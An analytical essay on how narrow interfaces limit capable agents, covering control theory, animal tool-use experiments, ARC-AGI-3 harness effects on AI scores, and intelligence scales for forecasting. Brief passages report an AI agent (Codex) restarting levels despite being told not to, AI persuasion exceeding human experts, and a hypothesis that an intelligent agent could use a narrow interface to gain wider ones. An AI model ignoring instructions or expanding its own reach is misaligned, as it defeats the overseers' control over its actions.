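Suppose every agent that has only a telephone fails to reach some goal. The failure is due to the telephone's limits if no agent could have reached the goal with one, but to the agents' limits if a more capable agent would have succeeded. So what we can learn from a restricted-actuator test depends on how much a narrow interface limits an agent that uses it extremely well.

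Everyone agrees that an agent cannot get outside its reachable set, whatever actions it chooses, just as no driver could stop the rolling cart with an actuator that changed only the cart's position. The dispute is about how much of the world an agent can reach through a narrow interface, and how much of that depends on skill.

### How many outcomes an agent can choose between

A slow actuator can make a task impossible even when the agent could reach every outcome given enough time. In *Interface bound agents #3*, billjackson7 imagines a robot that has to put ten objects on particular squares of an 8-by-8 grid. Specifying one square takes 6 bits, three for the row and three for the column, so the whole arrangement takes 60 bits. At one bit per second, the job takes at least a minute. If vibration shakes objects off their squares within about ten seconds, the job is impossible however intelligent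 the robot is, because ten seconds is only long enough to specify one square and part of the next.

That is correct if the agent must be able to produce any arrangement and nothing around it already stores the one it wants. But if a machine beside the grid holds a plan of that arrangement, the agent only needs to send one bit, meaning "start". The 60 bits measure how many arrangements the agent can choose between, about a billion billion, and not how much happens as a result of the choice.

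Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, gave a more general limit, the law of requisite variety, for any agent that tries to keep something steady. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* writes it as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

D stands for the disturbances that might occur, R for the agent's possible responses and E for the results. V is variety, which we can measure as the base-two logarithm of the number of possibilities. K is the variety that the surroundings absorb without any action by the agent.

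Suppose a greenhouse faces eight kinds of weather, or 3 bits of variety, and its heater has two settings, or 1 bit. With no insulation, at least 2 bits remain, so the greenhouse will reach at least four different temperatures over time, however cleverly the gardener uses the heater. If insulation absorbs 1 bit, the minimum falls to two temperatures. The gardener needs eight settings to hold one temperature without insulation.

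The argument assumes that the same response to two different disturbances produces two different results. That is true of a heater, but closing the roof keeps out rain, hail and snow. We should therefore count only disturbances that need different responses.

Ashby's law also applies to the number of responses, not the number of actuators. An on-off switch and a text channel are each one actuator, but the switch can carry only one bit, while a 20-character message of letters and spaces can carry about 95. The law therefore constrains the switch tightly and the text channel hardly at all.

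### What observation adds

An agent with enough responses still has to know which one to use. Principia Cybernetica Web gives a second reading of Ashby's law, in which the information available to an agent limits its ability to select appropriate responses.

However well an agent reasons, its estimate can't contain more information about the world than its sensor readings and prior knowledge supply. billjackson7 gives the example of sound. A recorder that takes 8,000 samples a second captures frequencies up to 4,000 Hz, enough for intelligible speech. At 100 samples a second it captures frequencies only up to 50 Hz, and the speech is lost. But someone who already knows that a caller will say either "yes" or "certainly not" may be able to tell which from a recording that a stranger couldn't follow.

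Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a limit on what an agent can do with such information. They measure uncertainty about a system as entropy, in bits, so a system that is equally likely to be in any of eight states has 3 bits. Their theorem is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

ΔH_open is the greatest reduction in uncertainty that an agent can achieve by acting without observing the system. ΔH_closed is the reduction it achieves by observing and then acting. I(X; C) is the information that the agent, or controller, C gets by observing the system's state X. ΔH_closed can exceed ΔH_open by at most I(X; C), so each bit observed adds at most one bit of control.

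Suppose a lamp in another room is equally likely to be on or off, and its only switch reverses its state. If an agent can't see the lamp, pressing the switch doesn't make the lamp any more likely to be off. Seeing the lamp gives the agent one bit of information, which lets it make certain that the lamp ends up off. If we replace the switch with one that always turns the lamp off, the agent no longer needs to look, so the new actuator replaces the sensor.

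*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* points out a subtlety in the term for blind action. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, with boxes 1 and 2 on the left and boxes 3 and 4 on the right. Lever A puts a ball from either left-hand box in box 1 and leaves a ball on the right where it is. Lever B puts a ball from either right-hand box in box 1, but moves a ball in box 1 to box 3 and a ball in box 2 to box 4. Pulling either lever blind reduces the uncertainty about the ball's position from 2 bits to 1.5. But an agent that sees which side the ball is on can pull the matching lever and be certain that the ball is in box 1.

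One bit of observation improved the result by 1.5 bits. This is consistent with the theorem because ΔH_open is the best blind reduction from any starting point, including one where the agent already knows the side. From that starting point, the matching lever removes 1 bit, and adding the 1 bit of observation gives the 2 bits achieved.

The theorem covers one round of observing and acting, according to *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012), which also mentions similar results for physical entropy over repeated rounds. An agent with a poor sensor can often compensate by taking many readings if the environment doesn't change too quickly. But thinking faster doesn't make the readings arrive sooner, as Pinker argued about experiments.

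Touchette and Lloyd call reducing uncertainty a prerequisite for reaching a goal, but an agent can reduce uncertainty without reaching its goal. A lamp that is certainly off is as predictable as one that is certainly on, even if the goal was to turn it on. A single bit can also decide whether a factory opens tomorrow, so the theorem's limit on how precisely an agent can steer does not limit how important the results are.

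### How chaos limits foresight

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an agent's first measurement has an error of δ and its prediction is useful until the error reaches Δ, the prediction lasts for a time of

t = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Here λ is the rate at which errors grow, and 1/λ is the error-growth time, the time an error takes to become about 2.7 times as large. Because of the logarithm, better instruments extend prediction only slightly. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only ln 1,000, or about 6.9, error-growth times. If the error-growth time is a day, a thousandfold improvement adds about one week of prediction, and a millionfold improvement adds about two.

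Touchette and Lloyd discuss a simple chaotic rule, the logistic map, in which each value x produces the next value rx(1 − x). With r = 4, starting at 0.300 leads to 0.04 after ten steps, while starting at 0.301 leads to 0.62. An agent that could measure the starting value only to the nearest hundredth could not tell which result to expect. All agents with the same instruments face the same limit on how far ahead they can predict, though a less capable agent may not be able to predict even that far.

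But an agent doesn't have to predict a system far ahead to control it. A cyclist stays upright by correcting each wobble as it comes, without foreseeing the next hundred. Touchette and Lloyd work out how much information such corrections require. If errors double at every step whatever the agent does, the agent needs at least one bit per step, which means measuring x to within half the width of the range where it wants to keep x. This requirement is modest, so chaos, though a severe limit on an agent that must act once and wait, is a much milder one if the agent can keep observing and adjusting.

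### How far a single channel can reach

Having few actuators may not tightly limit an agent, because what an actuator can achieve depends on what is at the other end. An agent that can only send text can get a house built if its messages reach builders who agree to the job, but it changes nothing if nobody reads them. The outcomes it can reach through text include anything its readers are able to do and would do in response to some message.

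Experiments can partly measure how much agents differ in getting people to do things. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, summarises a study by researchers from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute, Stanford University and the London School of Economics. In four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations about policy questions or donations to charity. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans, so having the same actuator, conversation, evidently did not limit both to the same level of success.

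These results concern opinions and donations, which fall far short of controlling what someone does. billjackson7 doubts that "hypnotic" persuasion is possible, because a conversation carries only a few hundred bits per second in each direction. To make a person take a specific action days later, an agent would have to estimate the state of the person's brain very well, and friends might talk the person out of it in the meantime. This is a plausible argument against complete control, but it is weaker against ordinary influence, where a short message can be enough, just as one bit can start a machine that already stores a plan. The dispatcher in the parcel example got a courier to drive across town without knowing anything about the courier's brain, because delivering parcels was already the courier's job.

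Skill can also make a great difference with one weak motor. Suppose a motor turns a frictionless pendulum but is only strong enough to hold it still at 11.5 degrees from the vertical. An agent that pushes steadily in one direction gets the pendulum to about 23 degrees before it falls back. An agent that reverses the push at the end of each swing gets it to about 23, 48, 76 and 116 degrees, then over the top on the fifth push.

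In some systems, combining actions well matters even more. A car can't roll sideways, but drivers shift it sideways whenever they park between two other cars, by steering one way and then the other as they move back and forth. Kalman's test, applied to a linear approximation of a parked car, would rule this out, because the approximation leaves out how the effect of steering depends on whether the car is moving. A skilled driver can get to parts of the reachable set that a less skilled driver would never find.

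According to a hypothesis that billjackson7 states but does not claim to have proved, a sufficiently intelligent agent could generally use a narrow interface to gain a wider one, and then repeat the process. If so, it would be hard to predict what an agent could eventually do from its initial actuators, and a test would measure what it is meant to measure only while those actuators stayed fixed.

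### Whether "raw intelligence" disappears

In the earlier of the two posts, billjackson7 divides "raw intelligence" between two equations. One describes how the agent estimates the state of the world:

x̂(t+1) = A x̂(t) + B u(t) + L [y(t) − C x̂(t)]

A and B describe how the world changes by itself and in response to the agent's output u, as they did for the cart. The agent's estimate of the state is x̂, its sensor reading is y, and C x̂ is the reading it would expect if the estimate were right. L determines how far the agent corrects its estimate when the two differ. The other equation describes how the agent chooses an output:

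u(t) = −K x̂(t)

K determines how strongly the agent responds to what it believes.

billjackson7 presents the work as exploratory, and admits in the later post to having been "fast and loose" with non-linear systems. That is a serious gap, because people, markets and most machines are non-linear.

Even if we accept the equations, they don't imply that agents with the same interface are equally capable. Suppose two agents weigh the same parcel 100 times on scales whose readings are typically off by 100 grams, in a random direction. One agent believes only the latest reading, which means setting L to 1, and is typically wrong by 100 grams. The other averages all its readings so far by setting L to 1/n for the nth reading, and ends up wrong by about 10 grams.

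The choice of K can matter even more. Suppose a cart is 8 metres from a mark, and an output of 1 moves it 1 metre. With K = 0.5, its distance from the mark falls to 4, 2 and then 1 metre. With K = 2.5, the cart overshoots to 12 metres on the far side, then 18 on the near side, then 27 on the far side. Both agents have the same sensors and actuators, but only the first gets closer to the mark.

The division is useful, but billjackson7's phrase about defining raw intelligence "out of existence" is an overstatement. The interface limits how well an agent can perform, and the agent's estimation and choice determine how close it comes to that limit. A restricted-actuator test is meant to find differences in estimation and choice.

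### Whether the "super" lies in the equipment

Some critics of the word "superintelligence" argue that the machines it describes would do the same kind of thinking as we do, but with more speed, more memory and many copies that share what they learn. On this view, "super" describes the machines' equipment rather than their way of thinking.

This uses "equipment" in a different sense from the restricted-actuator test, which fixes the means by which an agent changes the world but does not restrict its thinking. By that standard, an agent that thinks faster is more capable. Speed can also decide whether a task is possible at all. A person who checked one combination per second would need about 35,000 years to go through 2⁴⁰ combinations, while a machine that checked a billion per second would need 18 minutes. If the search had to be finished within a week, only the machine could do it, even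 though both use the same method.

Some advantages in thinking come from better methods rather than better equipment. A clerk looking for a name in an alphabetical list of a million will check about 500,000 names on average if he reads from the top. A clerk who opens the list in the middle, discards the half that can't contain the name and repeats will need at most 20 checks. Even if the first clerk worked a thousand times faster, the second would still finish about 25 times sooner on average. Critics could answer that people already know this method, so it isn't a new kind of thinking. But it is very unlikely that people have already found every good method, and the critics would need to show that they have.

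The critics have a stronger case about causes. A machine may outperform us because it is faster or has more memory, so we shouldn't assume that it has some quality of mind we lack. The difference in capability is still real, even if speed or memory explains it.

### Software without a body

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, objects to treating software as an agent in its own right. A program does nothing until some hardware runs it, and what it achieves then depends on the world in which the hardware operates. Bennett writes the result informally as

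f₃(f₂(f₁))

where f₁ is the software, f₂ is whatever interprets it, and f₃ is the surrounding reality, including any body. A claim about how well f₁ performs by itself leaves out two of the three things that determine the answer. Bennett calls this mistake computational dualism, after René Descartes's theory that mind and body are separate substances. The main example is AIXI, whose rank depends on the choice of reference machine.

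Bennett is right that software has no level of performance in isolation. The same file can run a factory on one computer and produce only an error message on another. But we can still compare two programs on the same computer in the same world. Bennett's argument therefore supports requiring tests to state their conditions and reports of the results to include them.

Bennett's preferred alternative, the enactive view of the mind, holds that thinking extends into what an agent does with its surroundings. Someone who works out a sum on paper, for example, is thinking partly with the paper. On this view, taking the paper away removes part of the process we wanted to measure as well as limiting the agent's means of acting, so it is harder to say what a restricted-actuator test restricts.

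Bennett proposes an objective limit on how efficiently any system can learn from examples, given a finite set of statements it can express. On this account, the best learner chooses the policy that fits the examples while ruling out as little else as possible. Bennett reports that such policies generalized to new cases at 110% to 500% of the rate of the simplest policies. However, the proof treats all tasks as equally likely. Bennett defends this as neutral between goals, but it is still a choice of weights, and the tasks an agent meets may be distributed very differently.

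### What would settle the matter for one goal

The question of whether few actuators limit a capable agent has no general answer, but it can have a definite one for a particular goal. The answer depends on whether the goal lies in the reachable set, how much information the agent needs to get there, and how far the best known policy (a rule for choosing actions from what the agent has observed) falls short of the best possible one. If that shortfall is small, the interface is the limit and better agents could gain little, but if it is large, the test can still distinguish better agents from worse ones.

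Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, show how to calculate an upper limit on how well any policy can perform with a given sensor, however much computing power it uses. They mention the debate over whether self-driving cars can rely on cameras alone. If a car with more sensors had a better safety record than the calculated limit for cameras, that would prove that cameras alone are inferior for the task, and no improvement in software could make up the difference.

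For a single decision, one version of their ceiling depends on the success rate p₀ of the best blind guess and on the information I that the sensor supplies. The success rate p of any policy must satisfy

p log₂(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ I

Suppose one of two roads is open, with equal probability, so a blind guess is right half the time. If the sensor supplies half a bit, the highest p that satisfies the inequality is about 0.89. A sensor that reports the wrong road 11% of the time supplies about half a bit, and an agent that always believes it will be right 89% of the time. This is the maximum, so a more intelligent agent could do no better with the same sensor.

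In an example with several steps, Majumdar and colleagues place a robot on a row of five squares, with the goal in the middle and lava at the right-hand end. The robot starts on any square except the lava, with equal probability, and can move left or right. At each of five time steps it earns 1 at the goal, 0 in the lava and 0.1 elsewhere, and it can't leave the goal or the lava once there. They consider a sensor that reports squares at random, so the robot doesn't know where it is. The figures for the first two plans and for the perfect sensor follow from the same rules.

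| Policy | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| Always go left | 2.525 |
| Always go right | 3.1 |
| Go left, then right, then right | 3.425 |
| Calculated ceiling with the useless sensor | 3.5 |
| Best possible with a perfect sensor | 4.1 |

The third plan reaches the goal from every starting square. Going left first saves a robot that starts beside the lava, and the two moves to the right then take any robot that started on the left to the goal. Agents with the same useless sensor and the same two available moves can differ by 0.9, depending on whether they find this plan. Once they have found it, thinking harder can gain them at most 0.075, while a better sensor could gain them 0.675.

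The calculation requires a finite list of actions and a model of the environment good enough to compute or simulate what each action does. We have no such model of the people who read a text channel, so we can't calculate the limit for a goal that depends on persuading them and have to rely on the best result so far. If a new agent does better through the same interface, we learn that the earlier agents had not reached the limit. We learn much less if every agent fails, because the goal may be out of reach or the agents tried so far may have missed a way to achieve it.

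## How bodies, tools and interfaces change test results

When an agent fails a test, the cause may be its equipment. Researchers who study animals have long had to consider this, because an animal can only take a test with the body it has, and a task designed for hands may not suit an elephant's trunk. Researchers who test AI models have the same problem with the software a model uses, but they can rerun the same model with different software and see how much its score changes.

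### Why elephants seemed to lack insight

In experiments by the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, chimpanzees suddenly worked out how to use boxes and sticks to get bananas that hung out of reach. Elephants did badly on tests of this kind, which was surprising because they have large brains and often use tools.

In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011) tested three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington. They first put fruit beyond the bars of the indoor enclosure and gave the elephants bamboo sticks. None used a stick to reach for the fruit, although they used the sticks to scratch themselves, hit the walls and pry at the doors.

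The researchers then moved outdoors and hung a branch with fruit on it above the elephants' reach. They left sticks in the yard again, along with an object an elephant could move and stand on. The two adult females had an aluminum tub, and Kandula, a seven-year-old male, had a plastic cube of the same height. For six sessions Kandula never moved the cube towards the food. In the seventh he rolled it under the branch, put his front feet on it and took the branch down. The next day he used the cube nine times to reach food and other objects. In later experiments he fetched it from a hidden passageway, used a tractor tire in its place, and stood on a large ball when he had neither.

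Foerder and colleagues think the stick was the problem because an elephant finds food largely by smell and touch, using the tip of its trunk. When it holds a stick, the tip curls back and may close, so the elephant can no longer smell or feel what it is reaching for. The trunk is both an actuator and a sensor, and a test that uses it as an actuator can stop it from working as a sensor. Standing on a cube leaves the trunk free to smell and feel for the food.

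Some researchers had blamed the earlier failures on the elephant's brain, suggesting that its large, widely spaced neurons process information slowly. If Foerder and colleagues are right, the tests never showed the mental weakness that this theory was meant to explain.

But the equipment can't explain everything, because only one of the three elephants solved the problem. The two females had 28 sessions between them and never moved the tub, even though both had been trained to push large objects. One success refutes the claim that no elephant can do this, but it is weak evidence of how many can. Kandula's success also may not count as insight, depending on the definition. *The irreconcilability of insight* documents that some animal studies define the word by how suddenly the solution appears and others by how the animal combines behaviors it already knows. That dispute doesn't affect the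 comparison between Kandula's failures with sticks and his success with the cube.

### Chimpanzees without the stick

In the trap-tube test, a chimpanzee has to use a stick to get food out of a tube without letting the food fall into a trap. In several of the studies reviewed by Seed, Call and colleagues in *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool-Use is Removed*, only one or two animals learned to do this. When the team gave eight chimpanzees a version that needed no tool, all eight learned to avoid the trap in 40 to 100 trials.

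They also tested 15 chimpanzees on a new task. Seven had experience of an earlier trap problem and eight did not, and about half of each group had to use a tool. Both the tool and the experience made a significant difference. Earlier results had suggested that most chimpanzees can't learn to solve this kind of problem, but the new ones suggested that most can if they don't have to use a stick. They still fell short of a general understanding of traps, since only one of the first eight transferred the solution to two tasks that looked different. Girndt, Meier and Call, in *Task constraints mask great apes' ability to solve the trap-table task*, drew a similar conclusion about hidden ability from tests of 37 great apes on a related apparatus.

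Martin-Ordas, Call and Colmenares (2008), in *Tubes, tables and traps*, point out that changing the apparatus may simplify the problem itself as well as remove an obstacle to solving it, so animals that succeed on the new version in studies like these may have solved an easier problem. Researchers can check this by keeping the problem the same and changing only the means of solving it. Völter and Call (2014), in *The cognitive underpinnings of flexible tool use in great apes*, used this kind of design when they had apes move a reward through a maze with traps, using either their fingers or a stick.

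### What ARC-AGI-3 asks

AI models act through a harness, the software that feeds a model information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The best-documented example of a harness changing a score comes from ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's ARC puzzles.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of 135 small video games. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by acting and watching what happens. The designers kept the controls simple so that the difficulty would lie in the games' logic.

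The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a typical successful human tester needs h actions to complete a level and the model needs a, the model's score for the level is

(h / a)²

up to a maximum slightly above 100%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count as actions. In this respect ARC-AGI-3 resembles the proposal to restrict an agent's actuators.

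The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the benchmark, describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it.

At launch the foundation gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, and the best models scored below 1%. It kept specially built harnesses off the official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of whoever built the harness. It had some evidence that the two could differ. Researchers had built harnesses while looking at only three of the public games, and the foundation tested them on the others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a version of one game without a harness and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game it scored 0.0% with and without it, because the harness supplied a strategy that helped in only some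 games.

### One model, two scores

Even without a special harness, some software has to pass the grids to the model and decide how much of the past it can see, and these decisions greatly affected the scores. In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, on the same 55 non-public games. The table gives the scores by how much the model was set to reason before acting.

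| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both harnesses gave Astra the same moves in the games, but they differed in what it could remember. With the Standard harness, the model writes visible notes and has to decide what to put in them. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses the earlier part of a long conversation instead of cutting it off, a process called compaction.

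OpenAI had already explained why this might matter in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), a report on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

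With both settings turned on, Sol scored 38.3% on the 25 public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI ran this test and had a stake in the result, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

In the table for Astra, however, the Provider Adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% even with no reasoning effort. The model should have little or no hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so retained reasoning seems unlikely to explain the whole gain. Compaction may explain much of it, or the setting may not switch reasoning off completely. ARC Prize's runs changed retained reasoning and compaction together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

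### Which score to compare

ARC Prize now reports both a Standard figure and a Provider Adapter figure. It prefers the Standard figure for comparing models from different companies, because every model is tested with the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Provider Adapter figure measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it.

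Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake. The proper comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still roughly an eightfold improvement.

The share of the 92-point gap between 7.8% and 99.9% that was due to equipment depends on whether we change the model or the harness first, unless the harness helps both models equally. It probably doesn't, since a model that is already close to 100% has little room to improve. Moving from Sol to Astra with the Standard harness adds about 55 points, and then changing to the Provider Adapter, along with a change in reasoning effort, adds the other 37. But if Sol would have scored 25% on these games with the Provider Adapter, changing the harness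 first would add 17 points, and then changing the model would add 75.

TNW also concludes that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. This is true but makes the gap sound wider than it is, because any developer can use the adapter's features, as TNW acknowledges. These features are quite different from a harness that contains a strategy for particular games. The Duke harness failed on a game it didn't fit, while the Provider Adapter improved Astra's results across a private set of games.

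A harness can also bring in knowledge from another agent. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes a software company's test in which Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 on the public games by learning from manuals written by GPT-5.6. The company was promoting its own product, so the exact figure needs independent confirmation. But the score clearly reflects discoveries that GPT-5.6 made. It measures how well Gemini can follow a game manual, which is useful to know but isn't what ARC-AGI-3 was built to test.

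### Whether the order changes

OpenAI's report seemed to show that a different harness could change how models rank, which matters more than raising every model's score without changing the order. On the official leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Sol scored 7.8%, but Sol scored 38.3% with its two settings turned on.

The two companies' models played different games, so that isn't a real reversal. Opus 5's official score came from the private games, while Sol's 38.3% came from the easier public ones, where it had scored 13.3% even with the official harness. According to TNW, Nvidia has also built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level. To find out whether the order changes, someone would have to run both models with both harnesses on the same games.

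ARC Prize's data allows a smaller comparison if we treat Astra's six reasoning settings as six agents. In 12 of the 15 possible pairs, one setting dominates the other. In the other three, the order depends on the harness. High effort scores below max and extra high with the Standard harness but above both with the Provider Adapter, while no effort scores above low effort with the Standard harness but below it with the Provider Adapter.

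These reversals are weak evidence. The settings that change places are no more than 1.5 points apart with the Provider Adapter, and each of the 55 games is worth about 1.8 points, so a different result in one game could have produced any of the reversals. The harness has a much clearer effect on the distance between settings. Scores span 45 points with the Standard harness and just over 3 with the Provider Adapter. A researcher who used only the Standard harness would therefore conclude that reasoning effort is crucial to performance, even though it makes little difference to scores with the Provider Adapter.

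Even when every model uses the same harness, differences in training could still explain their ranking. Opus 5 was developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 led Anthropic's Fable models by about ten points on ARC-AGI-3 but was statistically tied with Fable 5 on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles. These results are a reason to vary the games as well as the harness, though they don't prove that Anthropic trained for the test.

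### How to report and vary the interface

A test result should come with a list of what the agent could do, see and remember. The list should also make clear whether the testers removed an actuator or only told the agent not to use it. In ARC-AGI-3, a player can restart the current level at any time, and each restart counts as an action. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex sometimes restarted levels itself despite being told not to.

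It is also best to change one thing at a time. Karten's *Continual Harness* compares two harnesses using the same Gemini model, the same 25 games and matching connections to the games. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the harnesses must be the cause.

Testers should compare agents across several interfaces and report the separate scores. An average would not show whether one agent scores higher with every interface or each scores higher with some.

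Testing many interfaces is expensive. The 12 runs in ARC Prize's table covered one model and two harnesses and cost about $358,500 in total. Outside researchers are also limited to the public games, because the foundation does not release the private ones for general academic use. *Schema* (2026) uses the 25 public games, and only ten of those in its experiments on separate parts of its system. In practice, a tester can afford only a few interfaces and should choose ones likely to show differences between the agents.

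### When a restriction favors one agent

One objection to restricting actuators is that the same rule can handicap one agent much more than another. A text-only rule barely affects a language model, but a carpenter who has to build a shelf by sending messages can't use most of their skills. Tests that made elephants reach for food with sticks had the same defect, because every species was given the same tool but elephants couldn't hold it and smell the food at the same time.

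OpenAI objected to ARC-AGI-3 on the grounds that its models learn in training to keep their private reasoning as they work, so a harness that discards it puts them in a situation they were not trained for. Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he still excludes harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general-purpose settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies, but considers it acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

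This issue matters even more when models are compared with people. A person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a move ago, so a harness that preserves a model's reasoning is arguably fairer. People also see a colored picture, while the models in OpenAI's test received each grid as text. Giving both the same format would not obviously be fairer, because Haznitrama and colleagues found with other puzzles that models tend to do better with text and people can do better with pictures.

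Extra tools can bias the comparison in the other direction. ARC Prize also tested Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model write and run programs. In one maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. The human testers couldn't run code and had no scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

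No interface is neutral between all agents, but some results are still hard to attribute to the interface. If A beats B even with the equipment that suits B best, the choice of equipment can't explain A's lead. Astra and Sol come close to this case. Astra scored 62.7% without the two memory features, while Sol scored 38.3% with them on easier games.

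## What AI forecasts need from a scale of intelligence

Tests measure what existing agents can do, but forecasters have to make claims about agents that nobody has built yet. People often do this by plotting intelligence on a graph and extending the line. Whether this is reasonable depends on the forecast, because some forecasts require much weaker assumptions about the vertical axis than others.

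| Forecast | What it needs |
|---|---|
| "By 2030 an AI will prepare a household's tax return without help" | A pass-or-fail test |
| "AI will pass human level by 2030" | An order that includes people and machines |
| "AI progress has doubled in speed" | Equal intervals |
| "AI will be ten times as intelligent as people" | Equal intervals and a true zero |

Even ranking machines against people is harder than it looks. Suppose machines overtake the average person at translation in 2022, at bookkeeping in 2028 and at plumbing in 2040. They pass human level in 2022 if they have to be better at only one of these tasks, in 2028 if they have to be better at most of them, and in 2040 if they have to be better at all of them.

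Most arguments about whether AI is speeding up or "hitting a wall" require an interval scale, on which a point always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same amount of warming. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this point and argues that no measure of AI capability meets the requirement.

### How a change of scale can create acceleration

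Suppose a company releases one model a year, and the first four score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on one scale. The table also gives their scores on two other scales that rank them in the same order.

| Year | Score | Base-two logarithm of the score | Square root of that logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 1.73 |

Progress speeds up in the second column, stays steady in the third and slows down in the fourth. If the scores only rank the models, we have no reason to prefer one column to another.

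Two well-known measures of AI progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon, differ in this way. The time horizon, published by the nonprofit evaluator METR, expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at an 80% success rate. Models scoring 150, 155, 160 and 165 would therefore have horizons in the ratio 1:2:4:8, so a straight line on a chart of the index becomes an exponential curve on a chart of the time horizon.

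### From mouse to Einstein

The best-known scale in this debate runs from a mouse to a chimpanzee, then to a village idiot and Einstein. Yudkowsky argues that the human range is tiny when measured by number of neurons, brain structure or the evolutionary work involved, yet people imagine the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein as roughly equal to the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. An AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might therefore go from ordinary person to Einstein in a day.

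Scott Alexander writes in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) that he found this convincing until he saw data collected by the researcher Katja Grace. Chess programs took about fifty years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs also improved fairly gradually until AlphaGo.

Alexander considers several ways to reconcile the two. Grace's own explanation is that people carry different harmful mutations. Breaking a random part makes a machine worse, but the machine may still be hard to improve, so differences between people may reveal little about how hard it is to build something smarter. The brain may also be powerful but badly suited to chess, like an expensive gaming computer on which a child can run only Minecraft, and so has to build a calculator out of blocks. But driving uses abilities that evolution did give us, and in 2017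 self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

Machines might also be far above people at some parts of a task and far below at others, with an average somewhere in the human range. Alexander found it surprising that the average would land there so often. One reader's good explanation is that we only hold contests between people and computers when both have a chance.

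Alexander's last suggestion is that the human range really is wide. He imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The gap between the average person and Einstein is then ten times the gap between the mouse and the chimpanzee, and a machine that improves steadily will spend most of its time within the human range. On a logarithmic scale, however, the two gaps are equal, at one doubling each, which is the spacing Yudkowsky set out to correct.

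The problem also arises with real measurements. The encephalization quotient, which compares brain size with body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger than the gap between chimpanzees and people if we divide the scores (a factor of five against three), but smaller if we subtract them (2 points against 5). Alexander says he doesn't know which comparison to use, and the data give no basis for choosing.

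A forecaster can avoid the choice by asking how many years machines take to cross the human range. Time already has a unit, and we only need a ranking to tell when a machine passes someone. Grace's data give the number of years for individual tasks, and it varies enormously. Chess took half a century, while the best score on the ARC-AGI-3 games under standard conditions rose from below 1% to above 60% within 2026.

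*Let's stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI* (2025) argues that people and AI cannot be coherently ranked on one line, because no human upbringing would produce a person with an AI's combination of abilities. When its author asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words, the model wrote 401, although it could write computer programs and speak dozens of languages.

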